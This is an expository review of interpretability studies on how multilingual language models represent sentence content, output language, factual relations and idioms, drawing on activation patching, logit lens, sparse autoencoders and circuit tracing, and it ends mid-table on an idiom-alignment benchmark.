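Testing whether a state carries a particular sentence requires comparing donors that have the right sentence with donors that don't. Qian and Scherrer make this comparison in *Language Defaults Before Content*. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. For example, Gemma 3 4B might translate a sentence into English well from Hindi but badly from Kashmiri. They then copied the state at the last token of the prompt, a colon, from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time. The patch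 acts only while the model produces the first token of its answer.

A better translation after the patch could mean that the state supplied the meaning of the sentence, or only that it supplied a clearer signal about the task. They therefore used four donors:

| Donor | What goes into the failing run | Content it brings |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | the state from the successful run on the same sentence | the right sentence |
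| Shuffled | the state from a successful run on another sentence | a wrong sentence |
| Mean | the average state over all successful runs, rescaled to a normal length | no particular sentence |
| Difference | the average successful state minus the average failing state, added to the existing state | no particular sentence |

Their main measure is chrF++, which scores the overlap of letter sequences and words with a reference translation out of 100.

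The first effect of patching was to switch the output to English. In six pairs of translation directions, the successful run translated into English and the failing run into another language. Patching before layer 15 of Gemma's 34 layers had almost no effect. Between layers 15 and 16, the gain in chrF++ against the correct English translation rose sharply for every donor: from 8.0 to 28.5 for the matched donor, 7.8 to 28.5 for the shuffled, 5.8 to 31.8 for the mean and 6.7 to 29.4 for the difference. Depending on the pair, 68–94% of the answers were in English.

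With the shuffled donor, which came from a different sentence, the model's English answer matched the sentence in its own prompt just as well as with the matched donor. The state copied at layer 16 therefore carries the output language but nothing measurable about the sentence, so the model must get the sentence from the rest of the prompt.

Content first made a difference at layer 17. To isolate its effect, Qian and Scherrer used seven pairs in which both runs had the same target language, with 1,403 sentences in all. The matched donor improved the translation by 1.79 points, while the shuffled donor worsened it by 2.35 and the mean donor by 0.34. They report a gap of 4.43 points between matched and shuffled, but 1.79 − (−2.35) is 4.14. The two figures should agree because all donors were tested on the same sentences, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. It is too small to change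 the conclusion that translation improves with the matched donor and worsens with a shuffled one.

For most target languages other than English, the final choice of language came later still, at layers 22 to 24. Patches changed the language of the answer more often when the two languages were more different. They switched 44% of answers from Khmer to Chinese, but only 12% from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian. The logit lens gave similar results. When Gemma translated from English into Russian, the total probability of Cyrillic tokens stayed at 0.05–0.10 up to layer 23, then rose to 0.38 at layer 24 and 0.97 at layer 33.

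Two other models went through the same stages, though at different depths:

| Model | Number of layers | Switch to English | Content | Final language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The first two stages are less distinct in Llama because the switch to English built up gradually over layers 10 to 13 and the matched donor already had a small advantage (0.74 points) at layer 13.

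### How much of the sentence does the state carry?

The gain of 1.79 points is small. Qian and Scherrer attribute this to the failing run's output already being in the right language, so only the content could improve. That may be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why patching from the shuffled donor lowered the score by only 2.35 points. If the last state held a whole sentence, a patch from another sentence should often have made the model translate that other sentence, and the score should have collapsed.

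The six pairs that switch to English support the same conclusion. The shuffled donor's gain rose from 28.5 points at layer 16 to 31.8 at layer 17, even though the wrong content was supposed to arrive at layer 17. In the late layers, the mean donor did better than the matched one (36.3 points against 31.5 at layer 32), though the two were level on xCOMET-XL, a trained measure of translation quality that depends less on exact wording. The model could therefore translate a sentence just as well when the late state at the end of the prompt held nothing specific to that sentence. Perhaps the averaged state made the model start with a common word such as "The", and it could then continue from the source.

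All of this fits the spread-out content hypothesis, which holds that a sentence's meaning stays distributed over its tokens. The content that appears at layer 17 may be only the first word or two of the answer. More than half of the 1,403 sentences were to be translated into English, so an English word in the donor state could have helped even without any language-independent meaning.

But the experiment can't rule out a shared sentence representation somewhere else. The obvious place to look is the end of the source sentence, where the model has just read all of it. Qian and Scherrer patched the source sentence only in pairs where both runs had the same source in the same language. This changed nothing, but there was little to exchange. They also point out that a signal missing from the last position may be present at other positions or spread over several components.

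#### An answer or a letter?

They found a much larger effect on Belebele, a reading test in which each item has a passage, a question and four options labelled A to D. They chose questions that Gemma got right in one language and wrong in another. With the matched donor, accuracy rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17. With the shuffled donor it levelled off at 0.26, and with the mean at 0.24.

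A patch that carried only the answer letter, and not the meaning of the passage, would produce the same rise. The last token of the prompt is the colon after "Answer", and the next token is a letter, so the state at the colon could hold only "B". That letter is correct in both languages because the options come in the same order.

The results for the other donors are as expected in that case. The shuffled donor would bring the letter for another question, which would be right about a quarter of the time. The mean would favour the same letter every time and be right equally often. Accuracy with the shuffled donor was near 0.25 in Qwen and Llama too. Qian and Scherrer write that the matched donor transfers "the answer", but they do not consider whether it transfers more than the letter. Reordering the options in the donor prompt would test this, because a copied letter would then lead the model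 to the wrong option.

The comprehension result is very weak evidence that languages share the meanings of sentences. It still helps establish when the stages occur, since the answer appears at the same layer as content does in translation.

### Features and effects come apart

Qian and Scherrer next asked whether the switch to English comes from a few identifiable features. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rebuilds a hidden state as a sum of a small number of features. In Gemma, only 100 to 150 of the autoencoder's roughly 262,000 features were active at a time.

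Let r be the average successful state minus the average failing one. The columns of X are the directions of the 50 highest-ranked features, and β holds the weights that fit them to r as closely as possible. The proportion of r that these features account for is

R² = 1 − ‖r − Xβ‖² / ‖r‖².

It was 0.80 at layer 13, dropped to 0.48 at layer 15 and 0.54 at layer 16, and recovered to 0.76 at layer 17. So the features described r worst at the layers where adding r switches the model to English. Doubling the number of features raised the figure at layer 15 only to 0.54. Qian and Scherrer also identified the features that clearly responded to English or to the original target language, then added the English features, removed the target-language features, or did both. The answers stayed in their original language, although using whole donor states switched 76–97% of them to English.

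The results were reversed for closely related languages. Fifty features accounted for 91–95% of the direction that separates Swedish from Nynorsk, or Russian from Ukrainian, at layers 24 and 25. Yet changing those features did not switch the language, and even copying the whole state switched it in only 6–7% of cases, against a baseline of 0–3%. The model may determine the language at other positions, for instance by attending to the language's name in the prompt.

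Features therefore call for the same caution as probes in studies of shared meaning. A model may not use a feature that researchers find, and the signal may still be present when they find no feature. The negative result for English also depends on how accurately the autoencoder rebuilds the model's states. Gemma's was quite accurate (0.90–0.96, where 1 is perfect), but Qwen's reached only 0.45–0.73, and Llama's reached only 0.26–0.55, too low for the test to be informative in Llama.

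### Which comes first, the language or the content?

Dumas and colleagues found that Llama 2 determines the output language before the concept when it translates a word. They confirmed the timing by putting the same states into a prompt that only requires the model to repeat something, so that no second translation competes with the first. Qian and Scherrer found that the output language is determined last in sentence translation. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) reports a third order for sentences that state a fact.

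A prompt such as "The capital of France is" contains a subject (France) and a relation (CAPITAL OF), and the model has to supply the object (Paris). Fierro and colleagues copied the state at the last token of an English prompt into another prompt. By varying what the two had in common, they could tell what the state held at each layer:

| Donor prompt | Target prompt | A frequent answer | What the state had supplied |
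|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is" | "The language spoken in Germany is" | "Berlin" | the relation, but not the object |
| "France's capital is" | "El idioma oficial de Francia es" ("The official language of France is") | "París" | the relation, but not the language |
| "France's capital is" | "La capital de Alemania es" ("The capital of Germany is") | "Berlin", with the English spelling | the language, but not the object |

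In two multilingual models, XGLM and EuroLLM, patches in the middle layers transferred only the relation. Patches in slightly later layers also transferred the language, and the state contained the object only after that. In a third model, mT5, the relation and the language appeared at about the same time. This may be because a separate part of mT5 processes the whole prompt before the model starts to answer.

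The three orders look like this:

| Task | First | Then | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a word | output language | concept | – |
| Recalling a fact | relation | output language | object |
| Translating a sentence | English by default | content | final language |

The conflict between the first two is mostly about what counts as content. The object in a factual prompt corresponds to the concept in word translation, because both are what the answer names, and in both tasks the model determines it after the language. The relation is closer to an instruction. Fierro and colleagues similarly treat the last state as a function that the model applies to the subject. In word translation the function is "translate into Italian", so the instruction includes the language from the start.

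The sentence translation results are harder to reconcile with the other results, but the choice of languages probably explains much of the difference. In Dumas and colleagues' running example, the donor's output language is Italian. In Qian and Scherrer's results, English and well-resourced languages in Latin script switched at layers 15 to 17, at about the same depth as content or before it. Only the other languages, such as Russian or Chinese, switched late. Qian and Scherrer's measure also tends to place the switch at a late layer for these languages, because it counts a switch only when enough of the written answer is in the new language, whereas Dumas and colleagues tracked the probability of a single word.

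Some disagreement may remain after these adjustments. Nobody has run the same model on all three tasks with the same languages and measure, and in the experiments on phrases, word order came before both language and content. It seems safer to conclude that the sequence varies with the task than to look for one that holds for all multilingual generation.

#### A relation that crosses languages

Fierro and colleagues' results count against the strictest form of word-level sharing, in which each language combines shared words using only its own mechanisms. A state from "France's capital is" can make the model answer a Spanish prompt about France's official language with "París", combining a relation from English with a subject given in Spanish. In some languages, the English state even raised the probability of the right answer when both prompts asked for the same relation, as if it expressed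 the relation better than the state it replaced.

However, the model only has to retrieve this combination, because it has stored the fact that Berlin is the capital of Germany. The result therefore does not show that it could build a new meaning, such as "the dog bit the man", across languages. In every exchange between languages the donor was English, and Fierro and colleagues kept only facts that the model already completed correctly. They conclude that the subject, too, is represented in a largely language-independent way, but their evidence is indirect because they never moved a subject's state from one language to another.

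The donor's object almost never appeared in the target's language ("París" as the capital of Germany, for example). If the last state had held PARIS in a language-neutral form before the model chose a language, such answers should have been common. The model seems to retrieve the object directly in the language it is about to write, at least at that position.

### Questions that need two steps

Finding the opposite of "small" or the capital of France takes one operation. *Bridge Routing Heads* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that take two, such as "What is the capital of Rod Laver's country?" To answer "Canberra", the model first has to work out that the tennis player is from Australia. AUSTRALIA, which the question never names, is the bridge between the two steps.

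Kim and colleagues wrote questions of this kind in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish and gave them to Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They kept only questions for which the model knew both facts separately in the language concerned and could not guess the answer from part of the question. Then they looked for attention heads that pass the bridge on to the answer, scoring each head h by

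score(h) = z(first step) + z(whole question) − z(second step).

Each z is the head's importance for one kind of question, on a common scale. Australia appears in the second-step question, so a head that also matters there is probably not specialised in passing on an inferred bridge. The subtraction has little effect on the ranking, since ranking the heads by the whole question alone gives nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.962).

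The general set consisted of attention heads that scored high in all five languages and whose removal made correct answers less likely. It contained 70 of the 5,120 heads in Llama and 42 of the 5,120 in Qwen. Removing the whole set reduced the probability of the right answer by a factor of about 2 to 8 on average, depending on the model and language. Removing random heads from the same layers had hardly any effect.

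They also tried the opposite intervention, doubling the output of the general heads, on questions that the model answered correctly in English but not in another language. This corrected 37–52% of the failures in Llama and 12–35% in Qwen, while doubling random heads corrected about 10% and 5%, respectively. In many cases the model evidently had the facts but did not connect them strongly enough. The same heads help in Korean and in Spanish, which is evidence for a shared operation at the level of the whole question.

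Kim and colleagues found further sets of heads for each language other than English, and stress that these sets overlap little. The average Jaccard index was 0.017 in Llama and 0.057 in Qwen. But Llama's sets are so small that they could hardly overlap much. The search began with 204 candidate heads per language, and the last filter left only 8 for Korean and 11 for Chinese. Even if both languages had started with the same 204 candidates and the filters had kept heads at random, the two sets would be expected to share fewer than one head. Qwen's sets are larger (28 to 87 heads), so its low index is better evidence of separate heads.

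The last filter also exchanges states between languages, and is perhaps the most interesting part of the study for the question of shared representations. Kim and colleagues took a hidden state from a run on a question in a language such as Korean and inserted it into an English prompt that describes a series of things, such as Syria and Samsung. When the Korean question was about Rod Laver, the model described Australia in English. The model could therefore use a concept in another language even when it had inferred that concept from a description rather than read it as a word.

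That goes beyond translating single words, but the result calls for some caution. A head passed the filter if the bridge appeared in even one of several trials. People's names also stayed in English in every language, and "Rod Laver" in Latin letters might call up AUSTRALIA whatever the Korean words around it mean. AUSTRALIA is also a familiar concept with a one-word name. Once the model has found it, it no longer needs the structure of the description, whereas the meaning of "the dog bit the man" depends on the structure, which shows who bit whom.

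## Idioms: how a model retrieves the figurative reading

A model has to look up the figurative meaning of an idiom such as "kick the bucket", because it can't build that meaning from the meanings of the individual words. It can still compute the literal meaning, as it would for "kick the container", so the same three words can produce two competing readings.

Idioms could show whether languages share anything beyond the meanings of words. Testing this requires knowing where in the model the figurative reading appears, and so far researchers have looked for it mostly in English.

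### Idioms with meaningful parts

Some idioms are more opaque than others. Nunberg, Sag and Wasow (1994), in *Idioms*, distinguish "idiomatically combining expressions", such as "pull strings", from "idiomatic phrases", such as "kick the bucket". The parts of an idiomatically combining expression correspond to parts of its figurative meaning. Corver, Van Craenenbroeck and colleagues (2019), in *Introduction*, which opens a journal issue on idioms, give the example of "spill the beans", where "spill" stands for "divulge" and "the beans" for "the secret". Speakers have to learn what "the beans" stands for, but once they know, the two parts combine in the regular way. In "kick the bucket", no part of the meaning "to die" corresponds to "the bucket".

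The difference also affects how freely speakers can change an idiom:

| Change | "Spill the beans" stays figurative | "Kick the bucket" becomes literal |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | "The beans were spilled" | "The bucket was kicked" |
| Added adjective | "Bob spilled the juiciest beans first" | "Bob kicked the painful bucket" |
| Different noun | "Spill the gossip" | "He kicked the tub" |

The boundary between idioms with and without meaningful parts is blurry. Corver and colleagues point out that whether an idiom has such parts depends on how it is paraphrased. "Hit the road" seems to have none if it means "leave", but it does if it means "start on a journey". Some linguists prefer a continuum because some idioms allow certain changes and not others. A study of English and German texts in the same issue finds that speakers alter both kinds of idiom.

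A model could handle "spill the beans" by storing two extra word senses, REVEAL for "spill" and SECRET for "beans", and combining them as usual. "Kick the bucket" would need a single entry for the phrase. Mi, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Idiomaticity Decomposability Hypothesis*, looked for such a difference in BERT and ModernBERT, models that read a sentence in both directions. They compared each sentence s with a version g in which a plain paraphrase replaces the idiom. Then they hid one word j of the idiom at a time and measured the change in similarity:

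Δ(j) = |sim(s, g) − sim(s without word j, g)|.

A word counts as contributing to the figurative meaning if hiding it makes a large difference. Scores based on this measure correlated only weakly with people's judgements of how much an idiom's parts contribute to its meaning. The scores also had a small negative correlation with how flexibly writers use the idiom, although the theory predicts a positive one.

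This is weak evidence against the linguists' distinction, because hiding "bucket" could make a large difference simply by stopping the model from recognising the idiom, even if "bucket" has no figurative meaning of its own. People's judgements are not a firm standard either. Mi and colleagues cite one study in which fewer than half of the idioms received consistent ratings. It is unclear whether models store the two kinds of idiom differently, and the experiments below do not separate them.

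### Recalling the last word

The idea that models retrieve idioms in their early layers goes back to Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*. They wanted phrases that a model could complete only from memory, such as "play it by ear", where nothing in "play it by" suggests "ear" to someone who doesn't know the idiom. They removed idioms of fewer than four words, since "break a" could continue with "window" as easily as "leg". After also removing idioms such as "it's raining cats and dogs", where "cats" makes "dogs" easy to guess, they had 814 left.

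GPT-2 large, an older English model with 36 layers, completed 392 of the idioms. Haviv and colleagues used the logit lens to trace the predicted word's rank and probability through the layers. For idioms the model knew, the word was near the top of the ranking by about layer 20, but its probability was still below 0.1. The probability then increased sharply and ended above 0.6. For ordinary text and idioms the model got wrong, the probability ended at about 0.2, and the rise in rank was less distinct from the rise in probability.

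Haviv and colleagues then removed most of what the feed-forward networks added in up to three neighbouring layers of GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. Doing this at the first layer changed the prediction for every idiom. The effect fell steeply over the first ten layers, and removal from the upper layers rarely changed the predicted word. They conclude that the model retrieves the idiom in its early layers, and that later layers mainly increase its confidence. The first-layer result is less informative than it looks, because removing nearly everything a feed-forward network adds there would probably disrupt any prediction.

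The more serious limitation is that a model can complete an idiom without representing its meaning. It could learn that "bucket" often follows "kick the" without storing the meaning DIE. Haviv and colleagues studied how models recall an idiom's wording, but a model might retrieve the meaning in different layers.

Models also don't always need recall to understand an idiom. *Memorization or Reasoning?* (2025) finds that models interpret idioms more accurately when they have memorised them. But Qwen2.5 32B and DeepSeek-V3 were also accurate on Chinese idioms they had not memorised, perhaps because they could infer the meaning from the parts or the context. A model therefore has to look up a stored meaning only when the idiom is fully opaque.

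### Figurative and literal continuations

In *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, Oh, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the meaning rather than the wording. They chose 245 English idioms whose literal reading people had rated as plausible, and put each one into a sentence that stops just before giving a reason:

```
He would kick the bucket because he was so
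```

A model should favour a continuation such as "old" or "sick" if it reads the idiom figuratively, and "angry" or "mad" if it reads it literally.

Oh and colleagues used a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, to choose the words for scoring. It wrote a figurative paraphrase of each sentence ("He would die because he was so") and a literal one ("He would kick the container because he was so"). For each possible next word v, they compared the scores that the large model gave it after the two paraphrases:

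Δz(v) = z(v after the figurative paraphrase) − z(v after the literal paraphrase).

The 20 words with the highest differences formed the figurative set, and the 20 with the lowest formed the literal set. For any sentence s, the model under study then gets two scores:

F(s) = Σ P(v | s) over the figurative set,

L(s) = Σ P(v | s) over the literal set.

These scores measure the model's actual predictions, which is an advantage over measuring similarity between hidden states. But they allow only two readings per idiom, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that "break the ice", for example, can mean starting a conversation or easing tension.

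#### Knocking out the early layers

Most of the experiments used Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers, numbered 0 to 15. The first experiments were knockouts, which remove a component's specific contribution to test whether the model needs it. Each knockout replaced the output of one layer's attention or feed-forward network at the idiom's tokens with its average over all the idiom sentences. This keeps what the sentences have in common but removes what is specific to one idiom, such as "kick the bucket".

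Knockouts in layers 0 to 3 made figurative continuations less likely and literal ones more likely. For attention, the contrast was clearest in layer 1, where F fell by 0.30 and L rose by 0.16. From layer 4 on, knockouts at the idiom's tokens had little or no effect. The early layers were also crucial in the other models tested, Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5.

If the knockout had only blurred the meanings of "kick" and "bucket", literal continuations should also have become less likely, but L rose. In layer 1, removing the feed-forward network's contribution did much less damage to the paraphrases "die" and "kick the container" than to the idiom, so this layer seems to do something particularly important for idioms. In layer 0, the damage was large for all three sentences, presumably because that layer helps process words in general.

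Oh and colleagues conclude that the early layers retrieve the figurative reading and suppress the literal one. The evidence is better for retrieval than for suppression. Probabilities add up to 1, so when the figurative words lose 0.30, other words must gain 0.30 in total. The literal words could gain a large share because they are the next most likely, even if no component had been suppressing them.

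In *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?*, Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to distinguish 20 idiomatic sentences from 20 ordinary ones. In Llama 3.2 1B, the same model as above, the probe was most accurate (97.5%) from layer 12 to layer 16. This late peak does not conflict with early retrieval, because detecting that a sentence contains an idiom is different from retrieving what the idiom means. In Gemma 3 1B, accuracy was highest at the input (85%) and fell to near chance by the end. At the input, the model has not yet combined any words, so the probe must have relied on differences in vocabulary between the two sets. With only 40 sentences, it could have done so in later layers too.

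#### Moving the figurative reading into a literal sentence

Knockouts show what the model needs. To find out whether the same components are also sufficient, Oh and colleagues used activation patching. They first ranked the attention heads by how much removing each one lowered F and raised L, and selected 20 that ranked high on both. Fourteen of these are in the first two layers. They then copied the outputs of these heads and of the early feed-forward networks from the idiom sentence into the literal paraphrase:

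| Components copied | Mean change in F (standard deviation) | Mean change in L (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Idiom heads and early feed-forward networks | +0.17 (0.49) | −0.29 (0.58) |
| Random components | −0.008 (0.09) | −0.005 (0.11) |

When given activations from "kick the bucket", the model was more likely to continue "He would kick the container because he was so" as though someone were dying.

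The patch's effect varies widely between idioms. F is a probability, so it can rise by at most 1. If the patch had never lowered F, a mean rise of 0.17 would allow a standard deviation of at most √(0.17 × 0.83), or about 0.38. The actual standard deviation is 0.49, so the patch must have made figurative continuations less likely for some idioms. With 245 idioms, the mean rise is still reliably above zero, but the components are far from being sufficient for every idiom.

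The random control is also weaker than it should be. Of the 20 random heads that Oh and colleagues list, 16 are in layer 4 or later, where their own knockouts had little effect at the idiom's tokens. Random heads from the same early layers would have made a fairer comparison. Early outputs at "bucket" must also contain information about the word itself, so the patch may partly restore the wording "kick the bucket" and leave the model to retrieve the meaning afterwards. In that case, the result would be less direct evidence that the copied activations already contain DIE.

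#### Two routes to the next word

The model has to pass its reading of the idiom on to the final "so", where it predicts the next word. Oh and colleagues suspected that "because", the first word after the idiom, plays a special role in this. From layer 4 on, the states at "because" were arranged more like those of the figurative paraphrases than those of the literal ones.

They tested one route by replacing the state at "because" with the state from a paraphrase. To test the other, they replaced the states at the idiom's tokens but restored the original state at "because", so that the change could affect the prediction only by bypassing that word. The table gives the largest changes at any layer:

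| Route tested | After patching in the figurative paraphrase | After patching in the literal paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Through "because" | F +0.17, L −0.09 | F −0.10, L +0.13 |
| Around "because" | F +0.20, L −0.25 | F −0.10, L +0.10 |

The second row is the clearer result. Replacing the idiom's states with figurative ones made a large difference, which suggests that this route normally carries literal content. Replacing them with literal ones changed less, as expected if much of the content was already literal. In the first row, the two patches differ little, so the claim that the route through "because" favours the figurative reading rests partly on the similarity measurements. The second route, which Oh and colleagues call "direct", bypasses only "because", so the information could still pass through "he" and "was".

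If this account is right, the model still keeps both the literal and the figurative reading available when it reaches the end of the idiom, partly at different positions. Anyone who wants to swap an idiom's meaning between two sentences therefore has to decide whether to patch the idiom's last word, the word after it, or both.

#### What context changes

In a further experiment, Oh and colleagues put a sentence before each idiom to hint at the right reading, which the earlier sentences had not done. "His breath rattled after every step" suggests that the man is about to die, while "The vending machine ate his coins" suggests that he is about to kick something. They kept only idioms for which the context shifted the model's scores in the right direction, so the results describe how disambiguation works when it succeeds.

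After a figurative context, knocking out the feed-forward networks in the early layers had an even larger effect than before, lowering F by up to 0.62 and raising L by up to 0.66. After a literal context, a knockout in layer 1 still lowered F by 0.33, but L rose by only 0.09. The model apparently retrieves the figurative meaning, though less strongly, even when the context has already made it irrelevant.

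Attention in layers 3 to 7 then seems to correct the reading, using a literal context to favour the literal meaning. Knocking out this attention after a literal context made figurative continuations more likely and literal ones less likely, the opposite of what happened in the earliest layers.

A more selective patch supports this. An attention head compares a token's query vector with the key vectors of that token and the earlier ones, then uses the resulting weights to mix their value vectors. Oh and colleagues kept the queries at the idiom's tokens but took the keys and values from a run with the opposite context. This shifted the model's reading towards the opposite context, mainly when they patched layers 2 to 6. After a figurative context, the effect appeared as early as layer 0.

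Context may generally have less influence on idioms than on literal phrases. *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?* (2022) finds that in translation models, the words of an idiom attend more to one another and less to the surrounding text when the idiom is used figuratively.

### Tracing single idioms

Oh and colleagues averaged over hundreds of idioms. Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, examined only eight but traced the connections between their words in more detail. Gomes used Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers with eight attention heads each.

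To isolate what is special about an idiom, Gomes changed one word so that the literal meaning stayed almost the same but the figurative meaning was lost. "That was a piece of cake" became "That was a slice of cake" or "That was a piece of pie". He then compared the state at the last word of each version with the state at the end of "That was easy". By layer 4, the cosine similarity was about 0.6 for the real idiom and below about 0.45 for the altered versions. In later layers, the scores rose and fell together.

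The altered versions are a good baseline because they share most of their words with the idiom and show how much similarity is due to hidden states lying in a narrow cone. But the comparison does not show that the extra similarity comes from EASY. Both "That was a piece of cake" and "That was easy" are common remarks about a task, whereas "That was a slice of cake" describes food. A useful control would be to measure the idiom's similarity to another such remark, such as "That was hard". If that similarity rose just as much, the hidden states might encode only that the speaker is judging a task.

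#### Which connections matter

Gomes next used path patching, which replaces the information passing along a single connection rather than a component's whole output. It starts with the intact idiom and replaces each connection in turn with its counterpart from an altered version. The replacement stays if it changes the similarity to the meaning sentence at the chosen layer by less than a threshold. Otherwise, the original connection is restored and added to the "circuit", the set of connections that seem necessary for the idiom.

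The circuits were similar across the eight idioms. Attention moved information between the idiom's words mostly in layers 0 to 2, and the figurative meaning emerged in layers 3 to 5. Nearly all the computation took place at the last word, which is understandable, since "a piece of" can be followed by many words other than "cake". Only one circuit included attention at an earlier word, the "of" in "a piece of cake".

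Some attention heads mattered for several idioms, but none mattered for all eight. Patching head 0 in layer 2 reduced the similarity by 0.09 to 0.20 for six of them, and three heads in layer 1 mattered for several idioms each. "A piece of cake" relied mainly on head 5 in layer 1. For "rocket science", patching any single head reduced the similarity by no more than 0.03.

Gomes also describes "augmented reception", in which early processing makes an idiom's words attend to one another more strongly in later layers. In "piece of cake", for example, replacing "piece" with "slice" changes the query at "cake" by layer 2, and a head there attends less to "slice" than it did to "piece". In "kicked the bucket", even replacing "the" with "a" or "this" affects how two heads at "bucket" attend to "kicked". This would help a model distinguish the idiom from a near match such as "kicked a bucket", which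 normally has only a literal meaning.

#### A separate match for each idiom

A head that recurs might respond to a general sign that a phrase is an idiom, or it might have learned to match particular pairs of words. Gomes compared these possibilities for head 0 in layer 2, using four idioms of the form "He … the …". The table shows the dot product between the query at each noun and the key at each verb. A higher value means more attention from the noun to the verb.

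| Noun | "kicked" | "hit" | "missed" | "faced" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bucket" | 72 | 50 | 10 | 22 |
| "sack" | 14 | 81 | 25 | 44 |
| "boat" | 18 | 6 | 70 | 8 |
| "music" | 8 | 40 | 0 | 81 |

The real idioms are on the diagonal ("hit the sack" means "go to bed"), and each has the highest value in its row and column. If the head relied on one general idiom direction, "bucket" would match "missed" and "faced" nearly as well as it matches "kicked". Attention weights depend exponentially on these values, so even moderate differences determine where the head attends. Gomes concludes that each idiom has its own direction, which its two main words share.

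One would expect this if the model stores idioms individually, but the matches are not perfectly specific. When Gomes replaced "bucket" with "buckets" or "pail", the average value with "kicked" was still 66, so this head barely distinguishes "kicked the bucket" from "kicked the pail". The model must use other heads or the feed-forward networks to tell them apart. The table also covers only four idioms and one head, so another component might still detect idioms in general.

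### Where the two accounts meet

The two studies agree most closely on how early in the network retrieval happens. Oh and colleagues find it in layers 0 to 3 of 16, and Gomes in layers 0 to 5 of 26, which is roughly the first quarter of each model. Both also find a limited set of attention heads that help process many idioms. Because the studies used different models and methods, their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone. Together they extend Haviv and colleagues' claim from the wording of an idiom to its meaning, although retrieval in the newer models seems to use a smaller share of the network.

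The two studies agree only roughly on where in the sentence this happens. Gomes finds nearly all the processing at the idiom's last word, much as models combine the pieces of a split word at its last token. Oh and colleagues cannot confirm this because they intervened on all of the idiom's tokens together. Their results suggest that the figurative reading becomes dominant only at the word after the idiom, which Gomes could not check because the sentences in that study end with the idiom. The safest conclusion is that the figurative meaning first becomes available at or near the end of the idiom.

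Oh and colleagues show that changing the early layers changes what the model predicts, while Gomes measures only similarity at a middle layer. A component in his circuits could therefore affect that similarity without affecting the model's output. He also leaves out how the feed-forward networks process individual tokens, which he considers crucial for turning a literal representation into a figurative one. His circuits therefore describe how the model connects the words of an idiom better than how it retrieves the figurative meaning.

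Oh and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, but most of the detailed evidence comes from models of one or two billion, and all of it is in English. We can't infer from early retrieval what form the retrieved meaning takes. A model could match "kicked" with "bucket" by a rule specific to English and still retrieve the same representation of DIE that it uses for the verb in any language. It could also retrieve something that only later English processing can use. Oh and colleagues scored English continuations and Gomes compared English sentences, so both possibilities fit their results.

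## Idioms across languages: shared meaning or separate stores

Researchers have to compare idioms in two languages to find out whether "kick the bucket" and the French "casser sa pipe" lead a model to the same concept of dying or to separate English and French entries. Some pairs of idioms are far more useful for this than others.

### Four kinds of idiom pair

Torunoğlu-Selamet and colleagues worked with 89 language experts, who looked for counterparts of English idioms in 34 languages. Three of the pairs below come from their collection. The wolf pair is a familiar example from elsewhere.

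| Image | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | English "add fuel to the fire", Catalan "afegir llenya al foc" ("add firewood to the fire") |
| Different | Same | English "chocolate teapot" (a useless thing), Brazilian Portuguese "bacia sem fundo" ("basin without a bottom") |
| Same | Different | Italian "in bocca al lupo" ("into the wolf's mouth", a wish for good luck), French "se jeter dans la gueule du loup" ("to throw oneself into the wolf's mouth", to walk into danger) |
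| No equivalent idiom | – | English "chocolate teapot", for which Georgian has only a plain phrase meaning "absolutely useless thing" |

When idioms in two languages match in both image and meaning, success is weak evidence that a model shares their figurative meaning. A model that shares only the concepts ADD, FUEL and FIRE across languages can get from the English idiom to the Catalan one almost word by word, without retrieving the figurative meaning.

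The teapot and basin idioms share no image, so if a model could use its state for one in place of its state for the other, the two languages would have to share some representation of the figurative meaning. Pairs like this are therefore the best test of shared meaning.

The wolf idioms would make a good control. If the model's states for them were as similar as its states for true equivalents, the similarity would probably come from the concepts WOLF and MOUTH. If the model shares figurative meanings across languages, the states for the wolf idioms should start out similar and then diverge as it retrieves GOOD LUCK for one and DANGER for the other.

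When a model translates the English idiom "chocolate teapot" into Georgian, it has no Georgian idiom to retrieve. To convey the meaning, it needs a representation that ordinary Georgian words can express, such as USELESS. A successful translation would be evidence that the English idiom's meaning isn't confined to an entry linked only to other idioms.

Torunoğlu-Selamet and colleagues also estimated how often idioms in different languages use the same image. For each English idiom, they linked two of its counterparts if their literal translations shared a content word. On average, the largest linked group contained 56% of the counterparts. The counterparts of "beauty sleep" formed a single group across many languages, while those of "acid test" split into several. These figures probably overstate how much imagery languages share, because one shared word was enough for a link and the experts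 started from English idioms, some of which other languages had borrowed.

### The pull of the literal translation

Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *G-IdiomAlign*, tested whether models can find an equivalent idiom in another language. They took idioms with a single listed sense from Wiktionary, along with their English definitions. They turned each definition into a vector and paired idioms from two languages only if their definitions were each other's nearest match between those languages. Dropping the weaker matches left 18,785 pairs in nine languages.

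Idioms with similar glosses do not always have the same meaning. Human raters judged 65.5% of 200 Chinese–English pairs fully equivalent. For the other languages, a panel of three language models classified 68.5% of pairs as fully equivalent. Most of the remaining pairs were partly equivalent, differing in tone or strength, for example.

In a multiple-choice test, the model had to pick the equivalent from four options. For a Chinese idiom that literally means "kill people without blinking an eye", they were:

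- the equivalent idiom, "fish-blooded";
- a literal translation, "kill without blinking an eye";
- an idiom with a related word but another meaning, "bat an eyelash";
- an idiom with the opposite meaning, "have a heart of gold".

The table shows how often models chose each option when the target language was neither English nor Chinese. Guessing would give 25% in every column.

| Model | Equivalent | Literal translation | Related word | Opposite meaning |
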